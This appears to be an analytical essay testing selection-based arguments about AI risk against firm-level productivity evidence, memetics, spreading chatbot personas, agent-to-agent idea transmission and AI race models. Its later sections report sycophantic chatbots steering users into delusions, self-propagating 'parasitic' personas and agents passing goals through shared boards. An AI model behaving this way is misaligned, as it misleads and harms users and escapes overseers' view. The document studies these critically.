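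*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) applied both methods to 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. In the typical industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in the United Kingdom and −1 percent in Germany. The negative figure means that workers in Germany moved, on balance, towards less productive firms. Nearly all the rest came from change within firms, since the data could not identify true entry and exit. Dosi and colleagues had expected stronger selection in the two countries with freer markets, but did not find it.

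In their regressions, productivity explained somewhat more of the variance in growth, between 14 and 19 percent. In the typical industry β₀ was about 0.2 and β₁ about −0.2, so a firm that raised its productivity by 10 percent grew about 2 percentage points faster that year. But a firm that was twice as productive as its rivals in both years would grow no faster than they did, because the two terms would cancel. When Dosi and colleagues separated levels of productivity from changes in it, the levels explained almost nothing.

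This counts heavily against the replicator equation, in which a firm gains market share for as long as its productivity is above average. Even the effect of productivity changes may not be selection. If a furniture maker wins a big order and fills it with the same staff, its sales and its output per worker both rise. Dosi and colleagues expect problems of this kind to make their estimates too high, so selection on efficiency may be weaker than estimated.

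### Start-ups and closures

These samples leave out the smallest firms, and the American one includes only listed companies, so they may miss stronger selection among new firms. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, used a survey that followed independent American firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011. Among 863 firms with usable figures, productivity accounted for 19 to 21 percent of the variance in growth, and profitability for about 1.4 percent. Nearly all of the productivity effect again came from changes in productivity, while its level explained about 0.1 percent of the variance.

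A higher level of productivity did make a start-up less likely to close, but recent changes in productivity made no clear difference. A firm twice as productive as another was an estimated 10 percent or so less likely to close in a given year. Profitability had no significant effect. Productivity explained about 6 percent of the variance in closures, while the owners' characteristics, such as age, education and experience, explained roughly 11 percent.

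Many weak firms survived and some strong ones closed. About 53 percent of the closures were among the least productive two-fifths of firms, but 29 percent were among the most productive two-fifths. Some owners put up with poor results because they like the work, and others close a sound business because they have found something better to do. Dosi and colleagues left out firms that merged or were sold, since a buyer may want a company because it is promising.

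A difference between firms can explain a small share of variance and still matter in the long run. In a typical year, 9.1 percent of the firms in the least productive fifth closed, compared with 4.3 percent in the most productive fifth. If firms stayed in the same fifth and these rates continued for seven years, about half of the first group would survive and about three-quarters of the second. Luck decides many individual cases but partly averages out over many firms and years, while a lasting advantage accumulates. The survival gap would be smaller if firms often moved between fifths.

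In Canada, moderately productive firms grow faster than the most and least productive ones. Using corporate tax records, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* that growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, first rises with productivity and then falls. They also found that when the productivity gap between firms in an industry widens by 1 percent, growth is 0.06 percentage points lower. A wider gap puts more firms at the two extremes, where growth is slow.

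Earlier slides on the project, *Dispersion de la productivité et croissance des entreprises au Canada*, suggest one reason the leaders invest less. Median productivity was more than twice as high in the tenth of firms with the most capital per worker as in the tenth with the least, but the median fixed assets of the capital-rich firms were shrinking. A firm that already has plenty of machines can increase its sales without buying more, so slow growth in assets does not prove that the market failed to reward it.

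### Evidence for stronger selection

In American retailing in the 1990s, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that new establishments displacing much less productive ones accounted for virtually all of the growth in labour productivity (*The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*). In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (2006), they attributed a large part of this to the productivity gap between the independent shops that closed and the new branches of national chains.

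An establishment is a single shop, however, and Foster and colleagues note that much of the reallocation between shops took place inside firms. If a chain closes a small branch and opens a large one across town, this counts as an exit and an entry in the establishment figures, but the change is within one firm. When a chain's new branch replaces an independent grocer, there is selection among firms as well. This may also be the most Darwinian process in this evidence, since a new branch takes its methods from the chain's existing ones. Manufacturers that only grow or shrink leave no such successors.

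Another challenge is that the other studies measured value added per worker, which depends on prices as well as on efficiency. Suppose one concrete plant delivers 120 loads per worker and sells them at $80 each, while another delivers 100 loads at $100. If they spend nothing on inputs, the first earns $9,600 per worker and the second $10,000, so the less efficient plant looks more productive. If the second plant closes and the first survives, a researcher with only the revenue figures will conclude that the market removed the better plant.

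In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries in which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tended to charge less, while producers with high revenue per unit of input tended to charge more. Earlier work had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and therefore understated both. The 2005 version of the paper adds that young producers charge lower prices than established ones, so revenue figures also understate how much new firms contribute to productivity.

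Some of the apparent weakness of market selection comes from poor measurement, which weakens the case that markets hardly select at all. Markets select for profit rather than efficiency as such, and a plant's profit depends on both its costs and how much customers want its product. An inefficient plant next to a large building site may therefore outlive an efficient one fifty miles away.

Bellone, Musso and colleagues found in a 2008 study of French manufacturers, summarized by Dosi and colleagues, that profitability was the main influence on survival and that its effect grew as firms aged. Markets drove out firms that performed badly for a long time, but not those with temporary losses of efficiency. In a firm's first three years, a rise in productivity had no significant effect on its chances of survival, though it mattered more later. Bellone, Musso and colleagues suggest that size and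 access to credit may determine whether young firms survive. These results fit the finding that profitability did not predict closures among American start-ups, none of which was more than about seven years old when the survey ended.

### Method, period and industry

The arithmetic of a decomposition can change the answer a great deal. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues measured firms' shares both by number of workers and by sales, and reported how much each part contributed to productivity growth, averaged over industries and years:

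| | Change within firms | Shifts between firms | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, shares of workers | 104% | 41% | −45% |
| Italy, shares of sales | 153% | −30% | −23% |
| France, shares of workers | 121% | 63% | −85% |
| France, shares of sales | 89% | 12% | −1% |

The interaction term is negative if firms that raise their productivity lose share. When share is measured by employment, this can happen even if the firms sell as much as before. For example, a factory that installs robots and dismisses a third of its staff raises its output per worker while its share of the industry's workers falls.

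The four-country study by Dosi and colleagues split the interaction term equally between the other two parts instead of reporting it separately. Doing the same with the Italian and French figures would reduce the contribution of shifts between firms, measured by workers, to 19 percent in Italy and 21 percent in France. Measured by sales, the contribution would be −41 percent in Italy and 11 percent in France. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could conclude that selection was fairly important or that it worked backwards. In all of these versions, however, change within firms contributes more than shifts between them.

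Selection did not show up more clearly over longer periods in Italy and France, even though good and bad years tend to cancel out. When Bottazzi and colleagues averaged each firm's figures over four or five years, productivity explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in growth, and its effect was indistinguishable from zero in about half of the industries. But their method assigns permanent differences between firms to the unmeasured term u, so if an excellent firm outgrows a mediocre one for fifteen years, the difference is attributed to u and not to productivity. The four-country study corrected for this and still found that productivity levels explained very little, so the method is only part of the reason for the weak result.

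Estimates also depend on the decade studied. In *Estimation of the contribution of labour reallocation to productivity growth in Canada*, Bérubé, Dostie and Vilhuber found that most productivity growth in Canadian manufacturing came from improvements within firms, but that shifts between firms and the balance of entry and exit mattered much more after 2000 than in the 1990s.

Selection also differs between kinds of firm. In the four-country data, it was usually stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones. Among the American start-ups, changes in productivity explained 20 percent of the variance in growth in low-tech industries and 11 percent in high-tech ones. Dosi and colleagues also report slightly stronger selection in services than in manufacturing. Judging by the numbers of firms in their table, however, someone seems to have swapped the two labels, in which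 case selection was slightly stronger in manufacturing.

A whole industry may be too broad a unit for measuring selection. The Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so comparing the two carmakers' productivity does little to predict which will gain customers from its actual rivals. The four-country study suggests that this could explain why productivity levels matter so little while improvements help. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner tested the idea in 2012 on compact cars in Germany, measuring each car's fitness by its price and four of its features. Dosi and colleagues report that market shares in this narrow market moved as the replicator equation predicts. Selection can therefore be strong among close substitutes but weak among the firms in an industry, particularly when each firm sells many products.

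### Would competition remove cautious AI developers?

Hendrycks expects companies that hold their AI agents to strict rules to be outcompeted by less careful ones. Suppose we measure a developer's caution by the number of months it spends testing a finished model before release. Competition would remove cautious developers if testing reduced their income, lower income slowed their growth, and slow growth eventually drove them out of business. In ordinary industries, the last two effects are unreliable.

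If productivity explains 16 percent of the variance in growth, the correlation between them is 0.4. Suppose caution has a correlation of −0.3 with productivity and affects growth in no other way. Its correlation with growth is then −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12, so it explains about 1.4 percent of the variance in growth. Markets that select weakly for productivity are unlikely to select strongly against a trait that affects growth mainly by lowering productivity a little.

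The argument fails for a trait with a large and lasting effect on profit. The French evidence on persistent poor performers suggests how large and lasting that effect might need to be. A developer that releases each model a month late may suffer no more than a firm with an occasional bad year, but one that refuses for five years to sell its best models could run out of money. If hospitals and banks paid more for thoroughly tested models, caution could also raise profits, and selection would then favour it.

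None of these firms was an AI developer, and selection among AI developers could be stronger or weaker. The closest comparison is the high-tech start-ups, where the link between productivity and growth was only about half as strong as elsewhere. Dosi and colleagues suggest that innovative work takes years to pay off, and that credit can keep such firms in business until then. But there were only 152 of these start-ups, and most were tiny compared with a company that trains large models.

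Outside funding can make a cautious AI developer less vulnerable to impatient customers but more vulnerable to impatient investors. Thousands of customers usually leave gradually, but a few investors who all see long testing as a weakness can end a company in one funding round. A wealthy backer who values caution can also keep an unprofitable company going. Selection may therefore be stronger than it was among the companies in the start-up data, but it would depend on what investors believe about caution, whether or not they are right.

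Chance matters more because there are so few developers. With hundreds of firms, accidents tend to cancel out. If only one of six developers is cautious and it closes because of a copyright lawsuit, caution disappears from the industry although nothing selected against it. If that developer happens to own the best model, caution may spread for reasons that are just as unrelated to caution. A study of six companies could hardly distinguish either case from selection.

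The same proportional handicap reduces a firm's market share faster when the market is growing faster. Suppose a cautious developer starts with 20 percent of the market, and its caution makes it grow a sixth more slowly than its rivals. In a mature industry where the rivals grow 2.4 percent a year, it grows 2 percent, and after five years its share is 19.7 percent. If the rivals grow 120 percent a year and it grows 100 percent, its share falls to 13.4 percent over the same period, but its sales are 32 times what they were at the start. Market shares can therefore change quickly in a booming market without any firm being driven out. If growth later slowed, the developer would find it harder to survive, especially if it had large debts.

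Competition can affect firms substantially even when selection among them is weak. Statistics Canada reported in March 2026 that stronger competition is associated with faster productivity growth, based on data on nearly all Canadian firms between 2000 and 2019. It notes that competition moves resources towards more productive firms and also gives firms a reason to innovate and control their costs. AI developers under the same pressure could shorten their testing even if none of them lost a customer. In most of the manufacturing data, change within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts between them, so if average testing times fell, a researcher should first check whether developers had changed their own policies.

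## Memetics and why it stalled

When one AI developer shortens its testing because a rival has done so, a practice spreads even if neither company grows or closes. A Darwinian could look for selection among the practices themselves. Richard Dawkins suggested something similar for culture in general in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He introduced the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from mind to mind, much as organisms copy genes. Memetics, the attempt to turn this suggestion into a science, attracted many readers but few researchers. Several recent writers have revived it to explain how chatbots behave and how beliefs about AI spread.

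### Ideas that spread at people's expense

According to the anthropologist Aunger, Dawkins wanted the meme as an example of a replicator other than the gene and wasn't trying to found a field. Successful replicators make copies that are accurate, numerous and long-lasting (fidelity, fecundity and longevity). The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore took the idea much further in the 1990s. Blackmore argues in *Gene and Meme* that a meme may help people, harm them or make no difference to them, and that helping them is only one way for it to get copied. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain doesn't help its readers, but some of them will copy it anyway.

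Edmonds (2002), in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, gives two examples that show what memetics could add. People tell each other that the number 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester because it is true and useful, and anyone who needs to be sure will check the timetable. But usefulness doesn't explain why parents still sing one nursery rhyme and have forgotten another, since almost any monotonous rhythm might send a child to sleep. Persuasion doesn't explain it either, because nobody has to believe a rhyme to sing it. The surviving rhymes may just be easier to remember.

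Most memeticists were more interested in religion than in nursery rhymes. Chvaja (2020) writes in *Why Did Memetics Fail?* that their central claim was about harmful culture and that they didn't have enough evidence for it.

### Three challenges and a closure

Edmonds called himself a "memetic agnostic" and helped edit the *Journal of Memetics*, founded in 1997. In 2002, he warned that memetics would fade away unless it became more than a conceptual framework, and he gave its supporters three tasks.

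One was a conclusive case study. It had to identify something physical that people copied accurately many times, in unbroken lines of descent long enough for adaptation to occur. Success in being copied had to correlate with identifiable advantages over a long period, and the numbers had to agree with population genetics, including the Price equation (an easy test to pass). Edmonds suggested studying nursery rhymes or legal phrases. Lawyers repeat the exact wording that has succeeded in court, so that judges have no reason to interpret it afresh.

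Edmonds also wanted a falsifiable theory of when a memetic explanation works better than an ordinary one. Such a theory might compare how much a pattern helps its own copying with how much it helps the people who carry it. The remaining task was to build a computer simulation of believable individuals in which imitation, and then evolution, emerged without being programmed in.

The journal published 41 original studies before it closed in 2005 for lack of good submissions. In its last issue, Edmonds called memetics a "short-lived fad" that had obscured more than it had enlightened. Tyler, who defends memetics, objects that the article's only empirical evidence was a graph of citations. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) points out that Edmonds distinguished a broad evolutionary approach to culture from a narrow one, and aimed his criticism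 at the narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes.

Chvaja argues that this analogy between memes and genes led memeticists to spend their time on the wrong question, namely what a meme is. Some placed memes in the brain, for instance in patterns of connections between nerve cells, and others placed them outside the mind. They never agreed, and the argument took up effort that could have gone into testing hypotheses.

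### How accurately people copy

Memetics depends on accurate copying, but people rebuild much of what they learn, as Claidière and colleagues argued. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, one of those colleagues, says in the Edge talk *An Epidemology of Representations* that communication between minds does not work like a photocopier. Atran likewise argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that accurate transmission of culture is "the exception, not the rule".

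A detail that makes people more likely to retell a story can still disappear if they leave it out too often. Suppose a rare version of a story contains a detail that makes people 10 percent more likely to retell it, but one reteller in five leaves the detail out. Each round of retelling multiplies the share of stories with the detail by about 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the detail disappears. If only one reteller in a thousand left it out, the factor would be about 1.1 and the detail would spread.

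Gil-White (2005), in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, replies that Darwinian analysis does not need exact copying. He is right when copying errors have no consistent direction. If singers are as likely to sing a song too fast as too slow, and learners prefer to copy the faster singers, the song will still speed up. Sperber's objection is stronger when people tend to make the same changes, because these changes can then outweigh selection. His objection applies to memes, not to studying culture as a population of varied items, which Claidière and Sperber (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, do as well, along with other researchers.

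### Witch-hunts that nobody designed

The most interesting recent defence of memetics is a study of Europe's witch hunts. Between about 1430 and 1750, Europeans killed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Many historians have concluded that the persecutors sincerely feared witches and that nobody gained much from the killings. In *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, Hofhuis and Boudry (2019) ask why the persecutions still lasted so long.

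Beliefs about witches worked together as if someone had designed them to keep the trials going. Witchcraft was a secret crime, so courts dropped the usual limits on torture, and suspects confessed. Witches supposedly gathered at night for sabbats, so interrogators made suspects name others who had been there. Witches could supposedly fly, so the people they named might live far away. ProSocial World's *Witch-Hunting* (2023) describes how a few accusations in Trier in the late sixteenth century grew into an outbreak that shocked Europe.

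Earlier scholars explained witch-hunts by looking for someone who benefited, such as the clergy, the rich, city elites or men in general. Hofhuis and Boudry propose instead that some versions of witchcraft beliefs happened to cause more persecution, that this persecution spread those versions further, and that the effective elements built up over time. The philosopher Mary Midgley had used witch-hunts as an example against memetics, arguing that we have to understand the persecutors' motives. Hofhuis and Boudry agree, but although a judge's sincere fear explains why he tortured a suspect, it doesn't explain how the beliefs behind that fear came to fit together so well.

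Their account is more than a redescription because it could turn out to be wrong. Suppose each conviction leads to an average of 1.5 more through forced accusations. Ten convictions then lead to 15, and those to about 23. If the average is 0.5, the hunt soon dies out. Historians could use court records to check whether the average was higher where judges believed in sabbats. Even if it was, that would explain only how a single hunt grew. To show that selection put the beliefs together, historians would need evidence that regions with larger hunts passed their version of the beliefs to more places. Without it, learned writers may simply have combined ideas that seemed to belong together.

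*Comment on Boudry* (2018) presents memetics as a perspective that historians and psychologists can use occasionally, rather than as a separate science. This view is easier to defend but, like the generalized Darwinists' framework, it yields no predictions by itself.

### What dual-inheritance research had

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson started publishing on "dual inheritance" in 1976, the same year as *The Selfish Gene*. In their theory, people inherit genes from their parents and culture from anyone they learn from, and the two kinds of inheritance affect each other. Chvaja argues that the theory succeeded because researchers built models of learning and tested hypotheses with them, without first having to agree on a unit of culture.

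A model of conformity that Boyd and Richerson published in 1985 illustrates the approach. Each learner observes three people chosen at random. If two of them eat with chopsticks and one with a fork, a learner who copies one of them at random has a 2/3 chance of choosing chopsticks. For a conformist, the chance is 2/3 + D/3, where D measures conformity and ranges from 0 to 1. If p is the share of people who use chopsticks, the share among the learners will be:

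p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D at 0.5, chopstick use rises from 60 percent to 62.4 percent in one round, but falls from 40 percent to 37.6 percent. The same habit can therefore take over one town and vanish from another, depending on how common it is at the start. Experimenters can estimate D by showing volunteers two people doing one thing and one doing another, then use the estimate to predict what will happen in a new group. If a rare habit spreads steadily in that group, conformity can't be the reason.

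Memetics lacked a quantity like D that researchers could measure without first knowing what had spread. Memeticists often said that successful memes attract attention or are easy to remember, and researchers can measure both in advance, much as Eriksson and Coultas did for disgusting stories. The idea of a meme doesn't rule out such work, and Chvaja thinks memeticists could have done it. Chvaja also judges a theory's success by how many scientists accept it, which is not the same as whether it is true.

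Dual-inheritance researchers accept that some customs harm the people who follow them, so harmful culture does not distinguish their theory from memetics either. Hofhuis and Boudry note that Richerson and Boyd discussed witch trials as an example. By 2019 Blackmore was asking whether memetics differed from the rest of cultural evolution. "If they are the same, I might as well give up on memetics!" she wrote in a blog post that Chvaja quotes.

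### Chatbot personas as parasites

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Some users came to see these personas as companions and helped spread them by posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer texts for re-creating a particular one. Lopez calls most of these personas parasitic because they encouraged their users' false beliefs.

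The text of a seed can be copied exactly, but its effect is less reliable. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half the time they brought out a persona of the right kind. Some personas wrote messages in emojis and alchemical symbols. When Lopez asked several models to translate one, most found similar vague themes, and Lopez judged the fidelity "rather poor". In a follow-up, *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom.

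A bigger problem for the memetic account is that many of the similarities may not come from copying. Some users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own insights, and Lopez takes this as a sign that the main themes arose independently in most cases. Nearly all the cases also went back to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o. The cases surged in early April 2025, soon after an update, and declined in August, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew the model. Thousands of people were getting similar material from one source, which looks more like Edmonds's bus timetable than a nursery rhyme. Experiments by Perez and colleagues showed that text passed repeatedly through the same language model tends to converge even without competition.

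*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides some evidence of copying with changes. One user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. But a single person chose which wording to keep, as a breeder would.

Flattery could explain part of this without memes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that a chatbot biased towards agreeing with its user can lead even a perfectly rational person into false beliefs. This might explain why someone believes that a chatbot has awakened, but not why they post a seed for strangers. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested that they might do so out of misguided altruism, believing they are helping a conscious being. The commenter added that a memetic account cannot predict which ideas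 will spread unless it explains why people choose to spread them. That is right about prediction, although, as another commenter replied, the dynamics of copying are worth studying whatever people believe.

If users who had never seen a seed developed these personas as often as similar users who had, copying between users would not be needed to explain them. As further tests, Douglas predicts that personas that depend on long private relationships should become less harmful than those that spread through public posts, because a user in crisis may stop coming back. Features that help a persona spread should last, while decorative ones such as spirals should change. Douglas wrote that personas still looking much alike in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Researchers could now compare posts from 2025 and 2026. Douglas also allows that the differences may take longer to appear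 if few people are affected, so researchers should decide beforehand how many users and how much time would be enough.

### Ideas passed between AI agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, directly measured the spread of ideas among AI agents. They gave one agent an idea with instructions to pass it on, then followed it through a chain of up to ten steps. Some messages kept spreading just as well even as the original idea faded, because the agents rephrased it. Messages that asked for word-for-word copying preserved more of the idea, and a brief warning to the agents almost stopped the spread. Sperber's point about people therefore also applies to language models when they paraphrase, even though computers can copy text exactly. The experiment does not meet Edmonds's third challenge, because the researchers supplied the instruction to spread the idea, but it did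 measure how often an idea passed from one agent to the next.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) cites reports that AI agents in separate test exercises passed on information and goals through a shared message board, and calls this memetic transmission in Dawkins's sense. This was certainly transmission, but people also transmit information when they give ordinary useful advice, such as telling a friend which bus to take. Showing that the messages spread for reasons other than their usefulness to the agents would require comparing how widely equally useful messages spread.

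### Believing that AI should replace us

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) applies memetics to human beliefs about AI. Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, or at least inevitable. Kulveit argues that people who build AI while knowing its risks feel a painful tension, because they also want to see themselves as good. Successionism relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes of progress, so it can spread whether or not it is true.

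The copying here is very loose. Kulveit describes people remixing old ideas, such as AIs being our children or history having a direction, and no particular text or doctrine has to survive intact. It is also hard to say what would refute the general claim. Kulveit writes that some ideology will emerge, but that the winning combination is hard to predict. People can also relieve the tension in other ways, such as by deciding that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Kulveit regards successionism as one of the less common results.

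But one part of the argument is testable. Kulveit expects the tension to be stronger among people closer to AI development. Researchers could measure how uneasy AI engineers feel about their work, then show a random half of them a successionist essay and the other half an equally well-written essay on another subject. If Kulveit is right, the successionist essay should change the minds of uneasy engineers more than those of calm ones. If it changed both equally, the idea's appeal would probably not come from relieving tension. A survey showing only that successionism is common in AI companies would be weaker evidence, because successionists may be more likely to join those companies.

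Without such a test, people can use memetic explanations against almost any belief. A successionist could say that warnings about AI spread because fear holds people's attention, whether or not the warnings are true. The memeticist Richard Brodie counted fear among the four "buttons" he thought successful memes push, along with anger, hunger and lust.

### What exact copying changes

Sperber's objection hardly applies to model weights, since every intact download of the same Qwen file is identical. But Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying weights produces no variation, so a model that reproduced only this way would not evolve. New traits would have to come from elsewhere, such as developers' fine-tuning.

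Hintze shows that language models can also reproduce with inherited errors. In one experiment, a very small model produced a text containing the instructions and training data for building its successor. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring texts were exact copies, and the rest contained errors that broke the program. Hintze then added comments that the program ignored. A misspelling in one of them passed to all 20 offspring of the altered model, so harmless errors could be inherited. But Hintze thinks that reproduction by teaching offspring is, for now, technically and economically infeasible for large models.

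Exact copies don't guarantee the long lines of descent that Edmonds asked for either. Anyone can get Qwen directly from Alibaba, so a model can have millions of copies that are all one step from the source. Fine-tuned models are better candidates, since Laufer and colleagues found some lines of descent among them nearly 40 generations long.

The failure of memetics should therefore lower our confidence in selection theories of AI by different amounts, depending on what is being copied. It counts heavily against confident claims about personas and beliefs, which people and models rebuild as they pass them on. It counts somewhat less against claims about training methods, which engineers adapt but can also reuse as code. Inaccurate copying is mostly not a problem for weights and other files, but researchers still need to measure what makes a model spread separately from how far it has spread.

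AI could provide the conclusive case study that memetics never had. Seeds posted on public forums have dates, and their wording often gives clues to which earlier seed they came from. Researchers could test how reliably each seed brings out a persona, then check whether users reposted and adapted the more reliable ones more often.

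## The AI risk argument restated as competitive incentives

Hendrycks's warning about AI may not depend on memes or any kind of selection. For example, a company may shorten its safety tests because it fears a rival. An incentive account explains such choices by what informed people or organizations gain from them, without assuming that some of these actors survive while others disappear. If incentives can support every step of Hendrycks's argument, the Darwinian terms add nothing to it.

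### The argument without Darwin

The argument can be restated in five steps:

1. A company or government that puts more capable AI to work before its rivals gains customers, money or military strength.
2. Testing an AI, supervising it and limiting what it may do all cost time or money.
3. Each company or government fears that its rivals will skip some of these precautions.
4. So each takes fewer precautions than it would if it could trust the others.
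5. For the same reason, each hands more decisions over to AI, and people gradually lose the ability to take them back.

Hendrycks already makes most of these points and calls competition the "driving force" behind handing decisions to machines. The restatement leaves out the population of AIs that differ from one another, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, whereas the five steps show only that people will supervise powerful AIs badly. The pursuit of profit can still make AIs somewhat selfish. A company may prefer an agent told not to get caught breaking the law over one told to obey it, because the first earns more. A supplier may make its system hard to remove because customers who can't leave keep paying. But these incentives don't explain why an AI would preserve itself at the expense of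 both the customer and the supplier.

There is some evidence for the third step. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Leaders who want to slow down but keep going because of their rivals would say this. Some critics suspect that these leaders instead hope regulation will protect their companies from new competitors, which would also give them reason to say it. Voicing support is easy with either motive.

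The restated argument fits governments better than the original does. Only a few states compete to lead in AI, and losing would probably not make any of them disappear, so there is little selection among states. Fear of each other can still affect what they do. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports one refusal to cooperate, made despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

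### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the fourth step mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

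A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ describes how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

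Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The team keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost:

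s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero.

No team in this model copies another, goes out of business or leaves successors. Each team cuts safety because it expects the others to do the same. So competition can erode safety without selection. The model doesn't show that AI companies behave this way, and it assumes that one winner takes the prize and that teams know how much danger each shortcut adds.

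Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Let d be the leading team's capability advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just below s − d, so winning is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = d/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. When the teams' capabilities are close, the leader takes hardly any precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

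### Races that companies can slow

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of a disaster that would ruin everyone doesn't slow the race. Suppose that releasing a powerful AI carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each company $1 trillion, whichever company releases it. A company then expects to lose $100 billion whether it or its rival goes first. Because this expected loss is the same either way, only the reward for going first affects the company's decision.

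This reasoning assumes that someone will release the AI anyway. Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research.

Suppose both firms' profits grow 20 percent a year if they race and 10 percent if they hold back to keep pace with safety research. Racing adds ten points of growth, so both would do better by holding back if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above about 10 percent a year. But each firm also profits from getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the only equilibrium (a pair of plans in which neither firm gains by changing its own) is for both to race when the risk is low and for both to hold back when it is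 high. In between, either outcome is possible, and the firms can get stuck in a race that leaves them worse off than holding back would.

Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress until release, because a firm that cheats builds a larger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safer when they know less, but their teams decide only once, so discovering that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms decide repeatedly and can respond to cheating by racing. Whether governments should make AI companies disclose their progress therefore depends partly on whether the race will end in one decisive release or continue through many.

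The fourth step, then, isn't inevitable, because rivalry weakens safeguards only under some conditions. Those conditions are specific enough to investigate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to race: impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. These distinctions help a government decide what to change, because a law that makes companies pay for harm to others wouldn't make them less impatient.

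### Losing influence without a race

The racing models end in either disaster or success, so they don't show how people would lose control of decisions bit by bit. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues supply that fifth step in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves slowly and no AI ever tries to seize power. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As machines take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

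Suppose a port employs 1,000 dockworkers. A strike would close it, so the owners listen to them. If the owners automate the port and keep 50 technicians, the other 950 people can protest, but the ships will still be unloaded. The owners may have wanted only to save money. A government that once taxed the dockworkers' wages may now rely on taxing the port, and so listen more to the port's owners. Kulveit and colleagues stress that such losses of influence can reinforce one another, since economic power influences politics and culture.

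This argument is mostly about incentives. A port that refused to automate might go bankrupt, which would be selection, but the argument works just as well if every port automates and none closes. It is weakest at explaining why people wouldn't stop the process while they still had influence. Voters could tax automated ports and share out the money before the dockworkers lost their bargaining power. The argument holds only if they act too late, perhaps because each step toward automation looks useful at the time.

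### Spaniels, cigarettes and airlines

If incentives can explain weakening safeguards and the loss of control, perhaps restating the argument in those terms loses nothing. Boudry and Friederich come close to this view in *The Selfish Machine*. They call it "gratuitous" to say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by producing cute dogs, because we already know that people like floppy ears. Describing genes as selfish is useful mainly when nobody is doing the choosing, so describing an AI as selfish adds little if it spreads because customers like it.

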